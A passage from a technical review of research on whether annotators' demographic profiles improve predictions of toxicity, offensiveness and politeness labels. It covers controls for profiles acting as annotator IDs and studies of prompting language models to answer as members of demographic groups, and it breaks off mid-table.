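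More attributes make the problem worse. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* adds occupation to the same four attributes and counts 177 distinct profiles among these 262 people. If $u$ profiles belong to one person each and every other profile belongs to at least two, then $u+2(177-u)\le262$, so at least 92 annotators, or 35%, have a unique profile. The same calculation for the paper's doctor–patient data, which record eight attributes, gives at least 367 of 589 people, or 62%.

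To test their suspicion, Orlikowski and colleagues went back to the tests with familiar annotators and calculated scores separately for two sets of people. The first set had profiles that nobody else shared, and the second had the most common profiles in each task. For offensiveness, the second set was the 48 people with the five most common profiles. The attributes should help with both sets if the model had learned how demographic groups label, but mainly with the first if it was using profiles as IDs.

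The gains were largest for people with unique profiles, while people with common profiles saw no consistent or substantial gain. This reconciles the results of the two sets of tests, because a profile that identifies one person helps only if the model has already seen that person's labels.

Orlikowski and colleagues also consider whether people with rare profiles have had experiences that may affect their judgement more strongly. An annotator-disjoint split can't test this directly. If only one person has a given profile, that person is in either the training set or the test set, so there is nobody new on whom to test what the model learned about the profile. They think the ID explanation is more likely because real IDs improved the predictions so much. That argument doesn't seem decisive, since IDs would help whether or not rare profiles were meaningful.

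The failure on new annotators is a better reason to doubt the alternative. A model can use parts of a profile without having seen the whole profile before. If Asian annotators or people with graduate degrees shared labelling habits, the model could have learned those habits from other people and applied them to the man in the example. The test would miss only an effect specific to his exact combination of attributes.

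Comparing common and unique profiles provides almost no evidence about race outside the safety task, because in the other four tasks every common profile belongs to White annotators. In those tasks, the comparison can show that age, gender and education do little to distinguish one White annotator from another.

### Four controls

Together, the two experiments provide four controls for any study in which demographics seem to improve predictions.

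| Control | Comparison | What a gain from attributes would show |
|---|---|---|
| ID only | ID and attributes against ID alone | Attributes add something to what the model learns from a person's labels |
| Shuffled attributes | Real attributes against randomly reassigned ones | The information is in the attributes, not in the extra parameters |
| Annotator-disjoint split | Attributes against text alone, for new people | What the model learned transfers |
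| Common profiles only | Attributes against text alone, for people who share a profile with many others | The gain doesn't depend on singling people out |

The ID-only control is the strictest for annotators in the training data. Attributes that fail it could still help somewhat in predicting the labels of a person who hasn't labelled anything yet because, as the example of parents and non-parents showed, a few of someone's own labels can outweigh anything predicted from their group. The annotator-disjoint split tests whether attributes help with new people, but it needs many annotators to detect a small effect.

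When a model uses several attributes, the researcher should shuffle whole profiles among annotators. A unique profile then still identifies one annotator but no longer describes them, so any advantage of real profiles over shuffled ones must come from what they describe. Shuffling each attribute separately would tend to make unusual combinations more common than they are in the real data. The shuffled profiles might then identify individual annotators better than the real ones do, and the comparison would understate how much demographics help prediction.

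Recent work still often omits these controls, which are especially important when there are few annotators. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams predicted the label that a particular annotator, identified by an ID, gave to a text. It reports that the McMaster team's demographic model gained most from nationality and ethnicity. But in two of the competition's four datasets, the same four people gave all the labels. If only one of the four has a given nationality, that nationality identifies the person, and a gain from using it is no evidence of how other people of that nationality label texts.

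Neither of Orlikowski's experiments applies all four controls. The 2023 model has shuffled groups and a head for each annotator, which serves as an ID, but it uses only one attribute at a time and can't make predictions for new people. The 2025 study has the other two controls and the ID comparison, but no shuffled profiles. Adding them would take fairly little extra work and would test whether rare profiles contain any information about the people who have them.

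## Why some studies find that demographics help

Several studies report that demographics improve predictions, and some of them use the same data that produced null results elsewhere. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, by Leixin Zhang and Çağrı Çöltekin, challenges those null results most directly. Like the 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, it uses the toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues, but it gives the model each annotator's whole profile instead of one attribute. Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that demographics contribute substantially, both on those ratings and on the Measuring Hate Speech dataset.

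### Learning which profiles label alike

Their model turns annotator $a$'s profile into a vector $\mathbf{e}_a$ and joins it to the encoded text to predict the label. During training, it also compares the vectors of people who labelled the same text. The similarity of $a$'s vector to $b$'s, relative to everyone else in the batch of examples that the model is processing, is

$$s_{ab}=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{e}_a\cdot\mathbf{e}_b/\tau)}{\sum_c\exp(\mathbf{e}_a\cdot\mathbf{e}_c/\tau)}$$

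where the constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the measure favours the closest vectors. If $P$ contains the pairs of people who gave a text the same label and $N$ the pairs who gave it different labels, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(a,b)\in P}\ln s_{ab}+\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{(a,b)\in N}s_{ab}$$

The first term falls as people who agree get more similar vectors, and the second falls as people who disagree get less similar ones. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the usual prediction loss. The eight people who rated the hoodie comment form 28 pairs, of which 13 agree and 15 disagree. Training on that comment would make Ana's and Ben's vectors more similar to each other and Dev's less similar to both.

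The vector depends only on the profile, so if Ana and Dev had identical profiles, training could not separate them. Training can separate annotators more easily when profiles are detailed, and these have at least eight attributes, including education, political ideology, age and race.

The table shows F1 scores on individual labels for the "hateful" or "toxic" class only. The scores in the last row follow from the share of such labels in each test set.

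| Model | Hate speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, trained on majority labels | 0.415 | 0.486 |
| Separate head for each annotator | 0.608 | 0.543 |
| Text and profile, simply joined | 0.687 | 0.616 |
| Contrastive model without its contrastive loss | 0.681 | 0.634 |
| Contrastive model | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| Always answering "hateful" or "toxic" | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Zhang and Çöltekin attribute the weak results of separate heads, both in their own experiment and in the 2023 one, to the small number of labels each head learns from, often about 20 or fewer. The dataset counts imply that their experiment had about 10 training labels per person for hate speech and 7 for toxicity, compared with about 17 in the 2023 experiment.

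### Weak baselines and familiar annotators

Weak baselines make the benefit look larger than it is. On toxicity, the separate heads score lower than a model that always answers "toxic". The text-only model scores lower than a model that always gives the same answer on both tasks, and it seems to have learned almost nothing from the text. Its "hateful" predictions are right 43.8% of the time, only slightly above the 42.6% of test set labels that are "hateful".

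These results use Sentence-BERT to encode the text. With BERT instead, the text-only model scores 0.698 on hate speech and the contrastive model 0.708. With RoBERTa, the scores are 0.702 and 0.710. Both gaps are well within the variation between training runs. On toxicity, the contrastive model keeps a larger lead, 0.036 with BERT and 0.032 with RoBERTa. Some of that lead may come from training on individual labels, which the text-only model doesn't use.

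The split is by text, so the same people can appear in training and testing. From the paper's counts, 2,262 of the 2,263 people in the hate speech test set were also in the training set, as were 1,765 of the 2,656 in the toxicity test set. The paper has no model with shuffled profiles, and its only model of individual identity is the one with separate heads, so its results don't rule out that the profiles act as IDs.

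The paper's figures also give a rough idea of how identifying the profiles are. For each attribute, they include the probability that two random annotators have the same value, such as 0.244 for education in the hate speech data. If the attributes were unrelated, multiplying these probabilities would give the chance that two people share all eight:

$$0.244\times0.162\times0.343\times0.232\times0.503\times0.685\times0.777\times0.974\approx0.0008$$

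The average person would share a full profile with about two others among the 2,316 hate speech annotators, and with about five in the toxicity data. Most people would have fewer matches than these averages, because a few common profiles account for many of the matches. A profile could therefore identify individual annotators well in the hate speech data and somewhat less well in the toxicity data. Scoring the 891 new people in the toxicity test set separately would help show how much of the gain transfers to new annotators.

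Zhang and Çöltekin also use the learned vectors to rank attributes. In the hate speech data, an annotator's 50 nearest neighbours share that person's education 2.6 times as often as chance would predict, but their race only 1.2 times as often. This ranking is hard to interpret because two random annotators already match on race 68.5% of the time, so the ratio for race can't exceed 1.46. The model also computes the vectors from the annotators' profiles, so people with similar profiles would tend to be neighbours even before training.

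### Which data splits favour demographics

In *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, Cai and Zafarani (2026) do test on new annotators. They split the Measuring Hate Speech dataset at random 1,400 times, so that no comment or annotator appeared in both training and testing. On each split, they trained a small classifier with and without demographics and recorded the difference in AUC.

They measured disagreement about a comment by the entropy of its labels, scaled so that 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means the labels are evenly divided. With five "toxic" labels and three "not toxic" ones, the hoodie comment would score 0.95. The table shows how properties of a split correlate with the gain from demographics, first with the original labels ("hateful", "unclear" and "not hateful") and then without "unclear".

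| Property of the split | Three labels | Two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Average disagreement in training | −0.32 | −0.89 |
| Average disagreement in testing | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Number of training comments | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Number of test profiles also seen in training | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Demographics help most when people agree about the training comments but disagree about the test comments, when there is plenty of training data, and when the test profiles also appear in training. It makes sense that disagreement about the test comments matters, since differences between people can't explain labels on which everyone agrees.

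The role of training disagreement is more puzzling, because differences in how groups label comments should show up in the comments on which people disagree. Cai and Zafarani suggest that consistent labels give the model more stable examples to learn from. They also acknowledge that the properties are related to one another and that the correlations don't establish causes.

With three labels, average disagreement in training and testing, the number of training labels, and the overlap in profiles together explain 19% of the variation in the gain between splits. The rest has other causes, possibly including chance. The 1,400 splits also reuse the same people, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,400 separate datasets would be.

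How much demographics help also depends on the text model. In the paper's example, which uses one favourable split, adding real demographics raised the small classifier's AUC from 64.7 to 66.0 (on a scale from 0 to 100), while adding shuffled ones lowered it slightly, which is good evidence of a real demographic signal. But BERTweet, a language model pretrained on tweets, reached 78.0 from the text alone after fine-tuning on the same split, and adding demographics raised this only to 78.2.

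### Demographics as a correction

Cai and Zafarani then built a model that uses demographics mainly when the text leaves it uncertain. They first train a text-only classifier and freeze it. A second network takes the text and the profile and produces a correction $\mathbf{r}$, which the model adds to the classifier's scores:

$$\mathbf{z}=\mathbf{z}^{\text{text}}+\alpha\,\mathbf{r},\qquad \alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-\tau}{T}\right),\qquad u=-\frac{\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

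Here $p_k$ is the text-only probability of label $k$, and $K$ is the number of labels. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the uncertainty $u$, which runs from 0 to 1, into a gate $\alpha$, also between 0 and 1. The gate opens around the threshold $\tau$, and the constant $T$ sets how abruptly.

One of their models uses $\tau=0.55$ and $T=0.08$. If the text-only classifier gives a comment a 60% chance of being hateful, then $u=0.97$ and the gate is almost fully open, so Dev's profile can change the prediction. If it gives a 95% chance, then $u=0.29$ and the model applies only about 4% of the correction.

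The table shows the gains in AUC over the text-only classifier.

| | Measuring Hate Speech | POPQUORN, offensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Gain with BERTweet | +0.32 | +4.16 |
| Gain with ToxDect-RoBERTa | +0.16 | +2.27 |
| Annotators in the test set | 2,127, all new | 261, all seen in training |

The gate doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Removing it on Measuring Hate Speech raised BERTweet's AUC slightly, from 87.39 to 87.50, but lowered F1. Keeping the demographic correction separate from the text classifier probably matters more.

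A gain of 0.32 means that the model correctly ranks about three more of every thousand pairs of hateful and non-hateful labels. This gain is small, but it is evidence of transfer. The POPQUORN gains are roughly 13 times as large, but that experiment doesn't test transfer, because Cai and Zafarani held out only comments, not annotators. They thought that separating the annotators would leave too little data. Their split had 9,098 training labels, yet Orlikowski and colleagues had 9,105 from the same ratings even after separating the annotators. They found almost no benefit for new people.

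The two results are therefore compatible if the model can use POPQUORN profiles to identify individual annotators. Cai and Zafarani offer another explanation for the larger gains: the text-only model is weak because POPQUORN has much more disagreement and only 1,050 training comments. Testing on annotators who are not in the training data would distinguish between these explanations.

One of their comparisons counts against the ID explanation. On POPQUORN, replacing annotator IDs with demographics raised a model's AUC from 71.5 to 72.3. But the text-only classifiers did about as well as the model with IDs, so that model had apparently learned little about individual annotators. The IDs that Orlikowski and colleagues used were far more informative.

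### Gains that appear only in averages

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* that the conflict comes partly from scoring individual predictions. Leixin Zhang also co-wrote this more recent paper, which makes much more cautious claims about individuals. In three datasets, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in labels on the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups.

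Wang and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict whether a particular annotator would find a text offensive. The average F1 on individual labels was 0.357 without demographics, 0.355 with them, and 0.351 when the model also reasoned about how the annotator's profile might matter. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for each text and compared the result with the actual share of "offensive" labels, demographics reduced the squared error from 0.120 to 0.095, and to 0.075 with reasoning.

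Their explanation is that averaging over $n$ people divides the variance from individual quirks by $n$ but leaves group differences intact, which makes a small demographic effect easier to detect. This is true, but their comparison also favours demographics because a model without information about the annotators must predict the same yes-or-no answer for everyone. If 30% of people find a text offensive, it predicts either 0% or 100%. Predicting "yes" for a random 30% of annotators would get the average right without any such information.

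The same paper has evidence that this matters. Its models also directly estimate the share of people who would find a text offensive. Without demographics, the fine-tuned models' direct estimates had a squared error of 0.045, compared with 0.075 from averaging the best demographic predictions. Adding demographics reduced the error of the direct estimates to 0.037 with reasoning. However, the 0.037 comes from averaging many estimates for each text, one per annotator, and averaging alone can reduce error. A comparison with shuffled profiles would show how much of the improvement comes from the demographics.

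### The four controls applied

The table applies the four controls to the main experiments of studies that report a benefit.

| Study | ID only | Shuffled attributes | Annotator-disjoint split | Common profiles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Çöltekin | Separate heads, with no attributes added to them | No | No | No |
| Cai and Zafarani | Attributes in place of IDs | Yes | On Measuring Hate Speech only | No |
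| Fleisig and colleagues | Yes, but the IDs didn't help | No | No | No |
| Jury Learning | No | No | No | No |
| DEM-MoE | Only against a different architecture | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | No | Yes, by testing on other datasets | No |

The two studies that test new annotators find that demographics have little or no benefit for individual predictions. Wang and colleagues trained models on one dataset and tested them on the other two, where all the annotators were new. The models without demographics had the best scores for individual predictions.

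Cai and Zafarani compared real demographics with shuffled ones, using pairs of people who gave the same comment opposite labels. They measured how often their model gave the higher probability of a positive label to the person who had chosen it. The model did this more often with real demographics, which shows that the profiles carry information about how people label. On POPQUORN, the result may not show that this information is about groups. If the shuffle reassigned profiles label by label rather than person by person, the shuffled profiles would no longer identify anyone, and real profiles could do better just because they identify individual annotators.

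### Few labels per person

If each annotator gives only a few labels, a model can't learn much about them individually, and group information should be more useful. This explains well why separate heads do badly. It explains the 2023 null result less convincingly, because having few labels per person should have made that model's group layers more valuable. However, a poorly trained head may have failed to use what those layers learned.

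Some kinds of annotator ID can help even when each person has given few labels. IDs greatly improved Jury Learning, although people in its data typically gave only 20 labels each.

Label scarcity can make demographics look good next to a model of individuals that has little to learn from, but it can't create a strong demographic signal. If scarcity were the main reason that demographics help, the gains should be largest in an annotator-disjoint split, where the model has no labels from the people it is tested on. The gains there are close to zero in the five tasks of Orlikowski and colleagues. In Cai and Zafarani's main comparison on Measuring Hate Speech, no trained model gained more than 0.6 points of AUC.

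The toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues are the most promising place to look for such a signal. The contrastive model stays ahead on these ratings with every text encoder. DEM-MoE also did best on them, and they have an average of 213 labels per profile, compared with 44 for politeness. The ratings come from more than 17,000 annotators, easily enough for an annotator-disjoint test of full profiles, but none of the studies in the table ran one.

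### Comments about the annotator's own group

The differences that Goyal and colleagues found between rater pools suggest that demographics may matter mainly when a comment targets the annotator's own group. This effect could easily be missed in a typical dataset. Suppose 5% of comments target a group whose members are 30 percentage points more likely than other annotators to call those comments toxic. If they label the remaining comments as other annotators do, the share of all comments they call toxic is only 1.5 points higher.

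Zhang and Çöltekin make a similar point about their own data. Annotators received comments at random, and non-binary annotators gave only 64 labels in the hate speech test set and 86 in the toxicity test set. They recommend that all annotators label the same set of disputed comments.

Fleisig and colleagues found that adding demographics and survey answers reduced the error on individual ratings by 22% overall, but by only 18% for members of the group that a comment targeted. If the benefit came mainly from comments about annotators' own groups, we would expect a larger reduction for these annotators. But the model had less training data about them and often identified targets inexactly, so the own-group effect may be stronger than these figures suggest.

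Wang and colleagues describe a model that correctly predicted that a Canadian annotator would find a post about Canadians offensive, although most people did not. Such successes are uncommon. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models could predict the texts on which a group would depart from its usual tendency. Only the prompted models that reasoned about the profile did significantly better than chance, and they beat it by less than four percentage points.

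### Questions that already divide society

Demographics may also predict labels better on questions where political identity already divides people. The clearest example outside annotation is the vote for president, where recorded characteristics explained 71.9% of the variation. Political identity may likewise divide annotators more when they judge whether a comment about immigration is hateful than when they judge whether an email is polite.

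The studies use different attributes, which could explain some of the conflict between their findings. Zhang and Çöltekin's profiles include political ideology, while Orlikowski and colleagues' data cover only age, gender, race and education. An improvement from the longer profiles could come from the political information or from identifying people more precisely.

One result doesn't fit this explanation well. POPQUORN doesn't record politics, yet Cai and Zafarani had their largest gains there.

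None of these studies compares political with non-political texts. A direct test would record annotators' political identity and have the same annotators label both kinds of text. It would then measure, on annotators not seen in training, whether adding political identity improves predictions more for the political texts.

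## Asking a language model to answer as a member of a group

The models described so far learned from annotators' labels. Demographic prompting skips this step. It tells a general-purpose language model about a person or group and asks it to label as they would. For Dev, the prompt might be:

> How would a White man aged 30 to 34 with a college degree rate the toxicity of this text? Choose from "not toxic", "slightly toxic", "moderately toxic", "very toxic" and "extremely toxic". Text: "Kids with hoodies are going to be our future criminals."

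Asking a language model to answer as a group member is cheap and needs no labels or questionnaires from real annotators. It assumes that people in the group label similarly, and also that the model has learned from its general training how people with Dev's profile label and applies this knowledge when a prompt names them. Unlike a model trained on the group's labels, a prompted model has no labels from which to correct its mistakes about the group.

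Prompting largely avoids the problem of a profile working as an annotator ID, because the model hasn't seen that person's labels (unless the public datasets were in its training data). But a prompt can improve predictions for reasons unrelated to the group. For example, if a model usually rates too low, any extra words that raise its ratings will bring them closer to everyone's labels.

### Small gains and borrowed profiles

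*Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (Beck, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic test of adding demographic profiles to prompts. It covers 17 models, including InstructGPT, Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, and seven datasets on toxicity, hate speech, sentiment and stance, which is the side a text takes on an issue. The profiles changed up to 80% of a model's labels, but none of these changes appeared in all the models.

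For two of the datasets, they had the annotators' own profiles, so they could test predictions of individual labels. The table shows the accuracy of their two best models. The last row is calculated from the label shares they report.

| | Toxicity, no profile | Toxicity, profile | Sentiment, no profile | Sentiment, profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) | 43% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
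| OPT-IML (30 billion parameters) | 42% | 45% | 28% | 32% |
| Always the most common label | 52% | 52% | 41% | 41% |

Beck and colleagues conclude that profiles help to reproduce individual decisions. The gains are consistent but small, and both models do worse than giving the most common label every time. (The "majority" baseline in their own table scores only 6% on toxicity, which is the share of the rarest label.)

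Profiles seemed more useful for predicting the mix of labels on each text. Beck and colleagues prompted the models with five profiles per text and compared the resulting labels with the real ones using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. For the two models above, profiles reduced the divergence in 12 of 14 comparisons and never increased it.

However, five of the seven datasets had no annotator profiles, so Beck and colleagues used profiles from Kumar and colleagues' toxicity dataset. On a second toxicity dataset, the borrowed profiles reduced InstructGPT's divergence by 0.03, from 0.15 to 0.12. On Kumar and colleagues' data, the annotators' real profiles also reduced it by 0.03, from 0.32 to 0.29. The improvement may therefore come mostly from having several answers that can differ, regardless of whom the profiles describe.

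Beck and colleagues also paraphrased the instruction while keeping the profile the same, which changed between 2% and 35% of these two models' labels, depending on the model and dataset.

### Whom models agree with by default

Later studies first examined whose labels a model matches when the prompt names no group. In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and seven open models from the Flan, Tulu, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. For each text, they averaged the ratings within each demographic group and measured how far the model's rating was from each average.

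They conclude that all nine models were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian annotators. Their results support this for politeness but not for offensiveness, where two models showed no significant gap between White and Black annotators and a third was significantly closer to Black annotators. GPT-4's error was larger for Black annotators than for White annotators, by 0.22 points on offensiveness and 0.11 points on politeness.

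Noise could account for much of this. According to the dataset's counts, each White average for offensiveness is based on about 6.5 ratings, while each Black average, for comments that have one, is based on only about 1.6. If ratings of the same comment have a standard deviation of 1 point, which is roughly right for these data, an average of $n$ ratings misses the true average by about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.31 points for White annotators and 0.63 for Black annotators. A model that predicted every true average exactly would therefore show a gap of 0.32, even if the two groups didn't differ. Noise matters less for an inaccurate model, but the gap would still be about 0.16 if the model's own errors had a standard deviation of 1 point.

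*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) mostly avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with individual POPQUORN labels and including an intercept for each annotator. Both models' ratings were still further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', by about 0.2 points on offensiveness and 0.15 on politeness. On offensiveness, the distance also grew by 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age. Gender had no significant effect. The models do seem to lean slightly towards White annotators by default, but demographics explained little of the variation in distance.

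Their evidence on education is weaker. On politeness, the models' ratings were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from those of people without a high school diploma than from those of more educated groups, but people without a diploma gave only 76 of the 11,151 labels.

### Difficulty and sensitivity as confounders

A model can also appear to favour one group because that group labelled easier texts. Suppose that, for both groups, it matches 80% of labels on easy texts and 40% on hard ones. If a quarter of the first group's texts are hard and half of the second's are, the model will match 70% of the first group's labels and 60% of the second's.

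*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) examined how closely GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash match the ratings of different demographic groups, using 219,359 labels from five datasets. None of the prompts named a group. The models were closer to women's average ratings in four datasets and to men's in the fifth. Only the gap between White and Black annotators had the same direction in all five.

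They then modelled whether the language model gave exactly the same label as each annotator. With only demographics and the dataset as predictors, the pseudo-R² (a measure of fit similar to explained variance) was 0.015. It rose to 0.213 when they added the label and three possible confounders:

- the difficulty of the text, measured by how varied its labels are
- the annotator's sensitivity, meaning how high they rate a text compared with others who rated it
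- the annotator's agreement with others of the same gender or ethnicity

Matches were less likely on difficult texts and more likely with sensitive annotators.

The comparison is uneven because all the added predictors come from the labels themselves, while demographics are known before labeling begins. Adjusting for the confounders also doesn't remove the gap between White and Black annotators. The odds of matching a Black annotator were 7% lower than for a White annotator before the adjustment and 11% lower after it. Difficulty and sensitivity better explain why other apparent biases appear in one dataset and disappear or reverse in another.

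### What happens when the prompt names the group

Sun and colleagues also asked each model how a member of a given group would rate each text, and measured how much this changed the model's error against the group's average rating. On offensiveness, asking how a White person would rate the text significantly reduced the error for eight of the nine models. Asking about a Black person reduced it for three models, increased it for three and had no significant effect on the other three. On politeness, GPT-4's error rose by 0.13 points for Black annotators and fell by 0.11 for Asian annotators.

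GPT-3.5 had the largest improvement for Black annotators on offensiveness, but when asked how a Black person would rate the comments, it failed to give a valid rating for 71% of them, compared with 1.3% when the prompt named no group. The improvement is therefore based only on the other 29% of comments.

Schäfer and colleagues compared demographic prompts with placebo prompts, a test similar to a shuffled control. The placebo prompts gave the supposed annotator a height, star sign, house number, favourite colour and something they enjoy. Demographic prompts moved GPT-4o's ratings by an average of 0.19 points on offensiveness and 0.25 on politeness, but placebo prompts sometimes moved them more.

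Schäfer and colleagues argue that demographics still have a more systematic effect, because the size of the change varied with the attribute. For example, GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved by 0.29 points for non-binary people and 0.18 for men. This shows at most that the model responds to the attribute, because they measured how far the ratings moved, not whether they moved closer to the labels of the people described.

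### Trying every combination of attributes

Most studies compare prompts that give no attributes with prompts that give one attribute or a full profile. Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, tested every combination of attributes on toxicity, sentiment, politeness, offensiveness and emotion. The toxicity data record eight attributes, which gives 255 combinations. They used five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and averaged the results over three wordings of each prompt.

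Their main score is quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance:

$$\kappa=1-\frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often the model answers $i$ when the annotator answered $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often this would happen by chance. The squares make a miss by two points count four times as much as a miss by one.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues report that agreement peaks with one to three attributes and falls with the full set, but their graphs plot only the best combination of each size. On toxicity, there are 8 single attributes, 28 pairs, 56 triples and 70 sets of four, but only one set of eight. If all the prompts were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best of the 56 triples would typically score 2.3 standard deviations above average, while the full set would typically score about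 average. The graph would therefore rise and then fall even if the number of attributes had no effect.

Comparing the full set of attributes with the average for a single attribute avoids this problem. The table gives kappa for two tasks, with the averages calculated from the paper's results.

| Model | Toxicity: none | Toxicity: one | Toxicity: all eight | Politeness: none | Politeness: one | Politeness: all five |
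|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.230 | 0.223 | 0.231 | 0.372 | 0.397 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.275 | 0.251 | 0.258 | 0.349 | 0.258 | 0.239 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.157 | 0.189 | 0.240 | 0.435 | 0.392 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 0.100 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.244 | 0.114 | 0.119 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.271 | 0.448 | 0.359 | 0.365 |

On toxicity, prompting with the full set of attributes does better than the average single attribute for all five models. Compared with using no attributes, it does significantly worse only for DeepSeek and significantly better for Qwen. On emotion, the full set beats the average single attribute for four of the five models, while results on politeness and offensiveness are mixed. More attributes clearly hurt only on sentiment, where the full set does worse than the average single attribute for every model.

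Adding any attribute can change agreement substantially. Adding race reduced Llama's kappa on politeness from 0.349 to 0.252, and adding age, gender, education or occupation reduced it to between 0.237 and 0.282. On emotion, each of the seven attributes, including the occupation of the annotator's mother, raised Mistral's accuracy by 8 to 13 percentage points.

These shifts probably occur because adding attributes changes the question from how the model would rate the text to how someone else would rate it. Placebo prompts like those of Schäfer and colleagues would separate the effect of this change from the effect of the attributes themselves.

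### Directional coherence

Kamruzzaman and colleagues also found no significant correlation between how strongly an attribute predicted human labels and how well models did when given that attribute. They suggest that whether an attribute helps depends partly on *directional coherence*, or whether its subgroups treat the same words as signs of the same label. If "idiot" makes both men and women more likely to call a comment toxic, the word is coherent across gender.

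To measure coherence, they trained a linear classifier with a general weight for each word and an additional weight for each combination of word and subgroup. They took the 200 words with the largest subgroup weights and averaged the correlations of these weights between every pair of subgroups. On toxicity, coherence was 0.250 for race and 0.208 for LGBTQ status, which featured in many of the best prompts. On sentiment, it was −0.633 for gender.

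The reasoning is hard to follow, because a prompt names only one subgroup at a time. Naming the annotator's gender adds nothing if men and women respond to words identically, so it should be more useful if they respond in opposite ways, provided the model knows the difference.

The measure itself is also biased towards negative values for attributes with two main groups. The general weight absorbs what the groups have in common, so the subgroup weights mostly contain what sets them apart. Suppose the total word weights of two groups have the same spread and a correlation of $r$. With the usual penalty on squared weights, the correlation between their subgroup weights is

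$$\frac{5r-4}{5-4r}$$

A true correlation of 0.5 becomes −0.5. The measured correlations between men and women and between parents and non-parents are indeed negative in all five tasks.

Coherence also doesn't consistently predict which attributes help in the paper's own results. The importance of religion has almost no coherence on toxicity (−0.001), but it was the best single attribute for Gemma, raising kappa from 0.230 to 0.271. On emotion, country was the most coherent attribute, but including it reduced Gemma's accuracy from 73% to 47%.

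### Comparing whole distributions

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) tested whether giving a model a profile moves its answers towards the distribution of labels from the group the profile names. They used 23 open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Ministral 3, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 families, and the intimacy, offensiveness and politeness tasks in DEMO. They recorded the probability a model gave to each of the five possible answers, so one prompt produced a full distribution.

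Their score uses the earth mover's distance, another name for the Wasserstein distance that Orlikowski and colleagues used. If $P_k$ is the model's total probability for the lowest $k$ ratings and $Q_k$ is the share of the group that chose one of them, the similarity is

$$s=1-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}|P_k-Q_k|$$

which runs from 0 to 1. One of their examples is a Reddit comment that uses strong language to attack laws about women's bodies. Four men and four women rated how offensive it was, and Llama 3.1 70B predicted their ratings.

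| | 1 (not at all) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (very) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama, profile of a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Women | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama, profile of a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |

The men and women have the same average rating, 2.5, so comparing averages would show no difference between them. For men, the differences between the cumulative shares are 0.12, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.01, which gives a similarity of $1-0.35/4\approx0.91$. For women, the similarity is 0.67. Without a profile, the same formula gives 0.76 for men and 0.64 for women, so the profiles increased similarity for both groups, but much more for men.

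Without profiles, models generally matched White and college-educated annotators best. Among models with instruction tuning (further training to follow requests), similarity was 0.047 higher for White than for Black annotators. Some of that gap comes from differences in the number of annotators per group, because a distribution based on more people is usually wider and easier to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one random label per group for each text, the gap shrank but still favored White annotators in every instruction-tuned model. The education result is less stable. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to people with a high school education or less.

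### Who gains and who loses from a profile

Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, and the average effect was positive for every group. It improved five of the instruction-tuned models, left two unchanged and made five worse. For these models, the average effect was slightly positive for White people, men and people with a high school or college education, but negative for Black and Asian people, women and people with graduate degrees.

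Similarity fell most for Black annotators, by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, it fell by 0.087 on offensiveness. No minority profile reduced similarity on politeness.

Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as models moving toward majority groups and away from minority groups. That description fits race better than the other attributes, since women gave about half the labels. The gains for majority groups also depend on the prompt's wording. In a second version, written as an interview in which the annotator states their own attributes, instruction-tuned models got worse for all 16 groups. The loss for Black annotators appeared in both versions.

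They attribute the losses to stereotypes that the profile triggers. The table compares how far each group's actual average rating is from the average for all annotators with how far the profile shifts instruction-tuned models' ratings, converted to points on the five-point scale.

| Group | Offensiveness: real difference | Offensiveness: effect of profile | Politeness: real difference | Politeness: effect of profile |
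|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.20 |
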